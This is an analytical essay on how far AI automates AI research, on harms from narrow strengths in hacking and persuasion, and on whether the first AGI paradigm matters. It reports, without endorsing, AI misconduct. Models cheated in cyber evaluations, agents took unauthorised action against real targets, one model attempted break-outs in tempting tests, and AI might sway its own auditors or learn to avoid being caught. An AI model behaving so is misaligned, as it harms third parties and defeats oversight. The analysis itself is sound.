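In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. This figure refers to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, at which a person still supervises and approves the result. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. To be autonomous in this sense, an AI would have to notice a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement.

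Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal work records, including Slack messages. Anthropic had its own models do the rating. Such records may leave out work that people don't write down, such as time a researcher spends thinking about why an experiment failed. A model may also misjudge how much help another copy of itself needed.

OpenAI's equivalent milestone is the "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company announced in September, in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), that it had reached this milestone. The definition does not include a required success rate. In the data OpenAI published at the time, people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks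 of four to eight hours. A system that completed a third of its tasks alone might be very useful, but it would need a supervisor who could tell which tasks those were.

Nobody outside the two companies has verified these shares. When Anthropic published its index, it was still planning to bring in independent evaluators. METR's November review covered the pace of progress, not the 26% figure.

In an earlier outside review, METR (2026) examined the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. Anthropic had used a survey of how staff used its model as part of its evidence, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, its questions and how Anthropic framed them. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up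 research substantially before automating it completely. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the findings apply only to Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models.

### A test with unpublished research

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) ran a more open test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished projects for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Another run on one of the projects, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

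Because the projects were unpublished, the agents could not look up the original researchers' findings. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and both companies have since released stronger models. The original researchers may also have judged the results partly by how closely they matched their own approach. Still, the outcome fits reports from OpenAI's interviews that the models implemented ideas much more reliably than they came up with them.

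### Activity and pace

AI agents are doing much more work at these companies than they did a few months ago. In October, OpenAI's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher's agent use would cost about $2,400 a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, four times as much as in mid-August. That would come to $600,000 over 250 working days, although OpenAI's own costs are presumably lower. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

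The models have improved much more slowly. According to iXBT, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the industry since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is only about 17% higher.

This comparison could understate AI's contribution. OpenAI's average includes many months before the rapid growth in agent use, and Epoch AI's figure covers a period in which companies were already using AI in research. Improvements may also be getting harder to find, in which case progress might have slowed without AI. On the other hand, OpenAI has had more computing power. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but Help Net Security notes that OpenAI linked this to extra computing power as well as to Codex.

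In its September system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. METR later estimated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval that extends well above 2. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise more slowly than its measures of activity, because research has many possible bottlenecks.

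### How a high share can go with a small speed-up

Suppose a researcher spends 30 of every 100 hours writing code, and AI does 80% of that coding. If instructing the AI and checking its code took no time, the same work would take 76 hours, making the researcher about 32% faster. If they took half of the time saved, the work would take 88 hours, and the researcher would be only about 14% faster.

Anthropic's index is also hard to convert into a speed-up. If 26% of the work is at level 4, 64% at level 3 and 10% below that, measured by how long people would need without AI, the speed-up depends on how much human time each level still requires.

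| Assumption | Human time left at level 4 | Human time left at level 3 | Speed-up of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs little supervision | 10% | 50% | 2.2 times |
| AI needs a lot of supervision | 30% | 80% | 1.4 times |

These percentages are invented, and the calculation leaves out time spent waiting for experiments to finish. But it shows that with the same index, researchers' productivity could have more than doubled or risen much less. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how long people spend supervising work at each level.

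An AI that does poorly as an independent researcher can still speed up research a lot. *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, a 2025 essay, argues that tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how much a company's research is accelerating. A company can instead train models to write code from instructions, run experiments, look for bugs and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. These tasks take up much of a researcher's time, and the company can collect examples of them by recording its own staff. Teaching models which ideas are good is harder, because the evidence is scarce and arrives long after the idea.

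If the essay is right, companies can make large gains with current methods, without human-like learning. But those gains would come from assisting researchers, so they would still depend on how many researchers there are and how fast they can judge results.

OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. If a team's output were proportional to its size, the headcount trade would be worthwhile only if agents made the remaining members at least 1.67 times as productive. These answers are weak evidence because nobody had to give anything up, and programmers in METR's 2025 trial badly misjudged how much AI helped them.

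### Why experts disagree about the same evidence

CSET's report came out of a workshop in July 2025 with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. They included sceptics of rapid change such as Sayash Kapoor, and Ryan Greenblatt is among the report's authors. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past each other because they had different models of how automation would proceed:

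- **Explosion:** AI does more and more of the research and multiplies its pace by ten, then a hundred, then a thousand. Bottlenecks appear, but faster progress soon removes them.
- **Fizzle:** AI does more and more of the research, but each improvement takes too much additional work for progress to keep accelerating.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI takes over some activities, such as coding, but others, such as devising new research programmes, limit the overall pace.
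- **Expanding pie:** Whenever AI takes over an activity, researchers discover that further progress needs some new contribution that AI cannot yet make.

A rise in success rates from 23% to 46% fits all four. Someone who expects an explosion can say that agents are on course to do everything, and that the 25% rate for some kinds of code will rise once developers give them better tools. Someone who expects Amdahl's law to apply can reply that agents have taken over the tasks that are easiest to describe and check, so with fast progress they will only reach the tasks they cannot do sooner.

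Toner and colleagues therefore doubt that new data will settle the matter in advance. If nobody has observed a major bottleneck, there may be none, or research may not have reached it yet.

Some observations would still favour one model over another. The Amdahl's law model would gain support if researchers spent more and more of their time on the same few tasks, and the expanding pie model would gain support if new tasks for humans kept appearing. If AI did nearly all the research but capabilities did not improve faster, that would point to a fizzle or to a shortage of computing power for experiments.

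### Which indicators would help

Toner and colleagues propose three kinds of indicator. One is tests of broad abilities, such as completing long or poorly defined tasks and learning new skills while working, which could give early warning. Another, more specific kind is benchmarks of AI research itself, which they rank in four levels: engineering, running experiments, generating ideas and setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels, and they warn that there may be little evidence of progress in generating ideas or setting strategy until shortly before full automation. How quickly AI advances through the lower levels might give some indication of when it will reach the top.

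The third kind of indicator comes from inside companies. For example, a company could report how much computing power it devotes to experiments that AI designed, or the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. OpenAI's interviews about the ideas behind its models come close to the second measure. Companies may choose what to publish with investors in mind, so Toner and colleagues suggest several ways for governments to obtain the information, including confidential reports.

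In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose measures such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on computers and other capital instead of staff. They recommend using several measures together because none tracks automation perfectly. They also note that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and barely measure the ability to choose between ideas. Wen and co-authors (2025) provide some early evidence on that ability. In their experiment, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. If this carries over to the most important decisions at leading companies, AI could learn research judgement by training on past results, without years of laboratory experience.

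The most informative of these indicators about the need for human-like generality may be whether models learn new tasks from less data as AI does more of the research. If they do, Toner and colleagues expect the effects to spread quickly to other fields that don't depend on long series of real experiments. If models don't learn from less data, the rest of the economy could lag well behind the AI companies.

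## Harm from a few strong capabilities

Even if most of the economy lags behind the AI companies, their models could damage it. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its dangers. Production needs every essential step to work, but someone who wants to cause harm only has to break one. In his example, a criminal uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In his May 2026 talk, Jones linked this worry to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had announced the month before.

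### One step out of ten

Suppose production takes ten equally important steps, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If one step changes to *x* times its usual level and the other nine stay the same, the weak-link formula gives

Y = 1 / (0.9 + 0.1/*x*)

where Y is output as a multiple of its normal level.

| Factor by which one step changes | Output if the step grows | Output if the step shrinks |
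|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% higher | 9% lower |
| 10 | 10% higher | 47% lower |
| 100 | 11% higher | 91% lower |
| Without limit | 11% higher | Zero |

An AI that did one step in unlimited quantity would raise output by only 11%, while an attacker who cut that step to a tenth of its usual level would nearly halve output.

However, the loss may be brief. An attack that stops a factory for a week reduces its output that year by about 2%, while the 11% gain continues every year. The asymmetry therefore matters most for attacks that happen often and for harm that people can't quickly repair, such as deaths.

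An attack also has weak links, because failure at any stage can end it. The attacker has to find a way in, reach something valuable and avoid being stopped. An AI with one impressive skill is therefore not necessarily dangerous. It becomes more dangerous when it can complete the whole attack or supply the one skill an attacker lacks.

### Simulated attacks on computer networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, tests whether a model can complete a whole cyberattack. Its main simulation, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete it. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of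 ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If the steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% success rate would require about 96% reliability on each step, and a 60% rate about 98%. Small gains in reliability can therefore greatly increase the success rate of long attacks. An attacker can also try again, and at a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided the failures didn't alert anyone.

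AISI also tests individual hacking skills. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of the tasks models could complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on the six longest tasks, each of which takes an expert at least eight hours, so AISI needs harder tests to measure further progress.

The models' hacking ability is uneven too. In April, Mythos Preview could not complete AISI's second simulation, which involves the systems that control industrial equipment. It got stuck on the ordinary computer systems, so the result revealed little about its skill with industrial ones. The newer version completed it in three of ten attempts. A failed attempt doesn't show whether the model lacked hacking skill or couldn't keep to a plan long enough, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now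 match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. A long attack therefore requires some of the broader abilities people associate with general intelligence, even if it doesn't require learning on the job.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a set of rules for assessing a model's dangerous abilities and matching safeguards to them. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

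In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the first model the company considered Critical. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known security flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious flaws made public more recently, and it did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and produced working attacks.

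These are OpenAI's own results, and a company could exaggerate a model's abilities to impress customers. But the designation also led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development and release, and at first only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

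Yet Astra failed about four in five projects in the Remote Labor Index, so a model can reach OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking without being good at most freelance work.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found a similar strength in persuasion. The study, released in June 2026 and later extended, included four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI for a median of 14 minutes without being told which it was, and then rated their agreement again. The table compares the change in their views with the change after a non-political chat.

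| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters had chosen the policies, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, AI was still 4.1 points ahead. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the same charity.

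AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. When the researchers made it write messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It normally made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and about 12 under the restriction. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was, whether or not the claims were accurate. AI could therefore beat experts without understanding people better than they do.

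The effects also faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after four and a half months. The participants were paid to take part and had no existing relationship with the persuader, whereas a political campaign first has to get people's attention. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that reaching more people may matter more than persuading each one better.

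Persuasion fits Jones's asymmetry less well than hacking does, because changing one person's mind doesn't usually change public opinion. Persuasion fits better when a few people control an essential step. Hackenburg and colleagues mention scams, which until now have needed many human workers, and AI systems that might influence their own auditors.

### Defenders, real targets and human steps

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Once a software company fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update is protected against it. AISI notes that defenders have already reported large advances in finding flaws with AI. OpenAI plans to give defenders access to Astra's advanced abilities after the first testers. The British government is also trying out leading models for its own cyber defence. But *When AI leaves the lab*, a government article about this work, warns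 that tests in artificial environments give only a limited understanding of real-world use.

Defence also has weak links. An interest.co.nz commentary argues that the defender has a huge amount to protect, while the attacker needs only one key vulnerability. Defenders also have to do more than find flaws: they have to write fixes, test them and install them everywhere. If AI speeds up only the search for flaws, known flaws could accumulate unfixed, much as unreviewed code has accumulated in software companies.

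Firms can reduce the danger by adding backups. If two independent systems can each do an essential step, and an attack has a 10% chance of disabling each one, it has a 1% chance of disabling both. The chance of losing both is higher if they run the same software, because the attacker could use one flaw against both.

The simulations are also easier than attacks on real companies. AISI's networks are small and have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network and is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so some scores may overstate the models' skill.

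But AI agents have also attacked real targets outside simulations. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its evaluations had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. These incidents are too few to establish a success rate.

Serious attacks may also need people for some steps. In AISI's tests, people told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access. By Amdahl's law, the steps that need people would limit how much AI could increase the number of attacks. If AI did all the hacking instantly, a group that spent 80% of its time on hacking could carry out up to five times as many attacks, while one that spent 20% could carry out at most 25% more. In biology, the physical steps are a greater obstacle, and novices with AI did no better at the core tasks of the 2025 laboratory trial than novices without it.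 A group that already had laboratory skills might gain more.

AI systems can also carry out attacks that no person ordered. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of tests designed to tempt it, while Astra never did. But later in September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in its simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two organisations used different tests, so Astra may attack in some situations but not in others.

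### One supplier or many

On his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson accepts that an AI far better than all others at the military and security aspects of coding could destabilise the balance of power. He thinks the risk would be much smaller if many firms offered similar abilities to most customers, because rivals could then buy much the same tools.

So far, leads in hacking ability seem to last months rather than years. AISI found in July that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautions that this does not show whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

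If many firms sell similar hacking abilities, no single government or company gains a large advantage, but more criminals can obtain them. Jones remarks that nuclear weapons are manageable because they are so rare, and would not be if everyone had them. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra reduce the number of possible attackers, but they also let the company decide who gets the tools. If open models catch up within months, the restrictions mainly give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools.

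Competition between suppliers would also limit the political influence of persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a company could gain influence by deciding which positions its models will argue for, even if all its customers had equal access. That would be harder if customers could switch to a rival's model.

### Whether such harm would be transformative

If transformative AI is defined by its effects, those effects can be harmful. Karnofsky's examples of surveillance systems and autonomous weapons suggest that AI without human-like generality could be transformative if a few strong capabilities led to a catastrophe that killed a large share of humanity, or gave one group permanent control over everyone else.

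The harm observed so far is much smaller. Even frequent and expensive cyberattacks would not be comparable to the industrial revolution if firms could recover from them. Attacks that permanently changed how countries and companies protect themselves might make AI narrowly transformative, but it would still not meet definitions based on faster growth or the share of work that machines can do.

For now, harm from a few strong capabilities is mostly a separate reason to care about AI that lacks human-like generality. Even if weak links delay the economic benefits of AI for decades, serious harm may not take as long.

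Jones thinks governments should spend much more on reducing such risks. If people value avoiding small risks of death at $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP a year. The calculation assumes the 1% risk and, as Jones acknowledges, ignores how well the spending would work. Hanson would instead require AI companies to carry about $100 billion of liability insurance per event. If insurers thought the danger was high, their premiums would force companies to slow down or stop, and if they thought it was low, development could continue almost as before.

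## Whether it matters which kind of AI reaches general intelligence first

Governments could spend more on reducing AI risks, or make companies insure against them, without waiting for researchers to agree that AGI exists. This is the main reason to accept the fifth premise, that it matters less than people think which paradigm reaches AGI first. If language-model systems transform the economy or AI research before AGI exists, many of the most important decisions will have to be made then, even if a different kind of system later becomes the first AGI.

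*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) lists "grand challenges" that rapid AI progress would bring, including takeover by AI, highly destructive technologies, and new ways to concentrate power or lock in a society's values. Several could arise without AGI. For example, a ruler who could replace most soldiers and officials with machines would need the cooperation of fewer people, whether or not the machines learned as people do.

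But this only shows that some decisions come early. A first transformation need not be the last or the most dangerous. The industrial revolution followed the agricultural one, and nuclear weapons came after both. To conclude that the paradigm matters little, one must also believe that a later AGI would bring similar problems, or that dealing with the first transformation would prepare people for the second.

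### The successor argument

Ajeya Cotra expects AI systems that automate AI research to produce successors that learn from far less data. If she is right, language models' lack of some trait would only delay the wider transformation. Even if Patel is correct that most jobs require learning on the job, language-model systems that can do AI research could still lead to machines that do those jobs.

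Byrnes doubts that language models will find the next paradigm by themselves. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he predicts that they will help researchers the way earlier tools such as PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, did. He wrote this in June 2025, before an OpenAI researcher credited Codex with key insights behind GPT-6.2 Astra. But those insights improved an existing kind of model, so they are weak evidence that AI could discover a new kind.

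Byrnes also says he might not care even if he were wrong, because he considers the world before the paradigm shift a lesser problem that many others are already working on. Byrnes (2025) adds in *Foom & Doom 2* that if language models did become AGI, they would probably invent the more dangerous kind. They would hold back only if they were wiser and better at coordinating than people, which he doesn't particularly expect.

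The successor argument therefore supports both sides. It makes a missing trait less of an obstacle to transformation, but it means that AI with that trait, and any dangers it brings, could arrive soon afterwards. If language-model systems design the successor, its safety will depend partly on how reliable they are, and their developers will have to decide whether to let them build it.

### How long a new paradigm might take

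Some people argue that language models can't become AGI, that AGI therefore needs a new paradigm, and that it must be too far away to worry about. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rejects the last step in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb according to which the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. In a simple version, if *t* years have passed since the last major advance, the chance of another within *s* years is

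*s* / (*s* + *t*)

The first two rows of the table use Alexander's starting points. The last row uses the same formula with the roughly 70 years since the first neural networks.

| Last comparable advance | Years since then | Chance of another within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 25% | 53% | 74% |
| Modern deep learning | 16 | 16% | 38% | 61% |
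| First neural networks | About 70 | 4% | 13% | 26% |

Alexander also expects companies to adopt a new paradigm quickly. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power. He thinks they won't risk new paradigms while larger language models keep improving. If the improvement stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the alternatives they already had. He thinks progress would then continue from where language models left off, at about the same rate.

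The estimate depends heavily on the starting point. Patel thinks people have been failing to find a human-like learning algorithm for most of a century, which suggests using the last row. Even an advance as important as the transformer might not be the one AGI requires, and AGI might require several. Alexander argues that growing numbers of researchers make up for good ideas becoming harder to find. But if companies avoid new paradigms until scaling fails, as he also expects, most of those researchers will do little to bring one closer before then.

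These objections make a new paradigm less likely in the next few years, but they don't justify confidence that it is decades away. Byrnes guesses 5 to 25 years, and points out that getting from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 took only five. Alexander's claim that progress would continue at the old rate under a new paradigm is less well supported, because a different learning algorithm could improve much faster or start far behind.

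### A more sudden arrival

Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to lead very quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better and faster than people at working things out in essentially every field. He guesses that training a system able to build a billion-dollar company would take about 2 × 10²² operations, which is about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4 and roughly a fifteenth of what Greenblatt estimates a human brain performs in a lifetime. He does not defend the figure in the essay but links to a fuller discussion.

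He also thinks that once a first version seems relevant to AGI, reaching superintelligence might take no more than 30 person-years of research, compared with the millions of person-years in *AI 2027*. This might take two years at most, and perhaps only a single training run. The system might become superintelligent before companies sold it or used it much internally.

Byrnes thinks imitation gets language models to a high level quickly but may not take them far beyond existing human knowledge. Because brain-like AGI would not learn by imitation, most of the difficulty would come before it did anything impressive. Once it reached human level, a little more research and training could take it much further. Byrnes compares this to AlphaZero, which needed little extra work to go from the level of a skilled player to far above any human.

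Greenblatt replied that less efficient versions would come first. Developers would run them in large data centres and combine them with language models and imitation of human data, which would make progress more gradual. He expects someone to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. He also disputes the lesson from AlphaZero, because he estimates that going from a skilled human's level at Go to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power.

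Byrnes answers that slow progress requires some ingredient that is slow to improve, and he can't think of one. Greenblatt suggests the algorithm's efficiency could be one, since an early version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a brain. The history of language models fits Greenblatt's account, because the basic recipe is short but took years to refine. But Byrnes's prediction concerns a kind of algorithm that nobody has built, so the history of language models can't show whether he is right.

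A first transformation might also leave less for a later AI to exploit. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested that trustworthy AI systems could take the opportunities that a dangerous one would otherwise use to gain power, for instance by securing vulnerable computers or renting so many chips that few were cheaply available. Byrnes thinks this would not be enough, because a much more capable AI would find opportunities that earlier systems had missed. But if Greenblatt is right about gradual progress, defenders would have more time to adapt.

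### Different motives

Byrnes thinks today's language models generally behave decently because they learned mostly by imitating people. In his partly invented example, a model's chance of correctly proving a difficult theorem might be 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after training on text, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On a logarithmic scale, training on text accounts for about 95% of the improvement. Because the model gets its abilities from human behaviour, it also picks up many human habits, including kindness.

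Brain-like AGI would get its goals from a reward function, the part of the program that scores what it does. Byrnes imagines someone watching a man queue for ice cream. Most people would feel some sympathy for the man or some urge to fit in. An AI without social drives would learn only that standing there is a way to get ice cream, and would treat the man as one more part of its environment. If programmers punished such an AI whenever they noticed it behaving badly, it might learn only to avoid getting caught.

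People seem to have social drives built into their reward systems, so Byrnes thinks programmers could in principle build similar ones into a machine. He studies how the brain produces these drives, but says nobody yet knows what code to write.

His argument also applies to some future language-model systems. He thinks language models could become AGI only if developers relied much more on reinforcement learning and added continual learning, and that these changes would remove the reasons he considers today's models fairly safe. How much of a system's behaviour comes from imitation may therefore matter more than whether people call it a language model.

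### Forecasting and economic policy

If language models bring about the transformation, data on them are the right evidence for forecasting it. AI Futures Project considers METR's time-horizon trend, despite its flaws, the best single piece of evidence for when AI will automate coding. Redwood Research published a forecast that gave a bit below a 30% chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, up from around 15%. The same forecaster expected especially fast progress on large software tasks that are easy to check and require few new ideas.

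These trends are weak evidence about a paradigm that hardly anyone uses. Byrnes thinks that shortly before superintelligence, such a paradigm will probably be where probabilistic programming is today, a specialised field that has some commercial uses but is ignored by most people. Forecasters therefore need a separate estimate for each route. If language models had a 30% chance of automating AI research by some date, and a new paradigm had an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one would do so would be 37%.

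A milestone based on what AI can do covers both routes. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes one such milestone, self-sufficiency, to replace arguments about whether AGI already exists. The kind of AI matters to a forecast of self-sufficiency only if it changes the forecast date.

The right economic policy depends even less on the paradigm. Governments have to adjust unemployment benefits and taxes according to which tasks machines take over and how quickly. A junior programmer who can't find work because of Copilot needs the same help whether or not anyone regards Copilot as a step towards AGI.

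The paradigm matters more for long-term plans such as retraining. Language-model systems leave much physical and firm-specific work to people, so a programmer who became an electrician might have secure work for decades. Byrnes expects brain-like AGI to take over such work without a separate research project for each occupation. He thinks it could learn to operate an unfamiliar robot within hours, as a person can by remote control. The electrician's job might then be secure only until suitable robots became cheap enough. If superintelligence arrived before companies had widely adopted the new paradigm, governments would also get no warning from earlier job losses.

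### Safety research

Which paradigm comes first probably matters most for technical safety research, much of which concerns language models. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a summary of interviews, many respondents expected the first human-level AI to come from the same paradigm as GPT-4, with some changes. Only a handful predicted that it would need larger breakthroughs. Byrnes thinks probably more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect a continuous path from language models to superintelligence. If they are wrong, much of their work may not apply to the most dangerous systems.

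Greenblatt expects many or most of the techniques he works on to carry over. His examples are training on human ratings, interpretability (examining what happens inside a network), and control (which aims to prevent harm even if an AI works against its developers). He also thinks a new system might include a language model as one component.

Byrnes objects that ratings work on language models because they gently select among behaviours the models have already learned. In brain-like AGI, rewards would have to produce all the behaviour, and training that strong would exploit any flaw in the ratings. He also doubts that weaker AI systems could supervise stronger ones that keep learning. If an AI had spent six months planning a new company, a weaker AI could not check even one decision in a thousand without first learning much of what the planner had learned.

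*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* accepts that language models don't secretly pursue goals of their own, but takes this as a sign that they lack something AGI requires rather than a sign that AGI will be safe. This argument works only if general intelligence brings such goals with it, which is one of the main points in dispute.

Funders can divide their money before settling these questions. Work on language models is urgent because companies already use these models, which may also help design their successors. Work on brain-like AGI needs to start early because, if Byrnes is right, there will be little time for it once that kind of AGI looks promising. Even someone who thinks Byrnes is probably wrong could support more of this work, since so few people do it now.

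### Regulation by training compute or by capability

Regulators can decide which AI systems to cover based on how much computing power was used to train them or on what they can do. Training compute is fairly easy to measure, and only a small number of companies can afford to train the largest language models. But a rule for training runs above 10²⁵ operations would cover GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵, and not Byrnes's hypothetical system, which would take 500 times less compute than the threshold. He expects that tens of thousands of groups could train such a system once the method was known.

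If Greenblatt is right that early versions would need large data centres, a compute threshold would still cover the first dangerous ones. It would become less useful as the algorithms improved, so regulators would have to lower it or find another test.

A rule based on dangerous abilities would apply to every paradigm, but a system that learned during use could pass a test and acquire such an ability afterwards, so regulators would have to keep testing it. They would also need to know it existed. Byrnes considers it very unlikely that governments could control researchers who experiment with small models and publish their methods. He mentions that the US once tried to restrict exports of an algorithm, but the algorithm spread anyway and courts struck down the restriction as unconstitutional.

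Byrnes (2023) argues in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that a pause on giant training runs could backfire. He thinks a pause would probably help if transformative AI comes from scaled-up language models, because developers could not build it without those runs. But if it requires a new algorithm, a pause might push researchers away from scaling and towards finding one, which he fears. He does not measure this effect. A pause could also reduce the money and AI tools available for developing new algorithms, so its overall effect is uncertain.

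Byrnes would prefer researchers to keep ideas that could lead to transformative AI private, as companies in most other industries do with their research. He doesn't expect this to delay transformative AI by much. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to notice or prepare for a new paradigm. Some other measures would be useful whichever kind of AI reaches general intelligence first. For example, he suggests governments announce that AI companies can cooperate on safety without breaking competition law.

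### If language models stall

Language models might also stall before they transform either the economy or AI research. If they did, no transformation would precede AGI, and the main argument for the fifth premise would fail. Language-model systems would not invent their own successors either, so it would matter a great deal which paradigm came next.

In June 2026, Byrnes added a note to his 2023 post saying he regretted the word "plateau". Each new version of the chess program Stockfish beats the last, but chess programs will never take over the world. Language models could likewise keep improving at some tasks and never manage other tasks that transformation requires. *A Bear Case* similarly predicts continued progress but no AGI from any known way of improving AI.

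Rising benchmark scores therefore don't refute this view unless the benchmarks test what language models supposedly can't do. One of Byrnes's examples of such a task is founding a company and growing it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. An AI that did this would be strong evidence against his view. But an AI could fail this test and still automate AI research, so repeated failure would not show that language models had stalled before becoming transformative.

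If they did stall, forecasters would lose the trend that Alexander wants to extrapolate and would have to rely more on very uncertain estimates of when a new paradigm might appear. The data centres would remain, so companies could scale up a promising new method quickly. But disappointed investors might cut the funding needed to find one.

If language models were not the first to reach general intelligence, safety researchers would have more reason to study other paradigms, though they might have longer to do it. Byrnes argues that even a 25-year wait would not justify putting the work off, since people plan that far ahead when they build infrastructure or save for retirement. Compute thresholds based on language models would need revision before a more efficient method appeared. Economic policy would deal with a technology that had taken over some tasks but left most work to people, and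 firms might continue to hire fewer beginners. Criminals could still use language models' existing hacking abilities.
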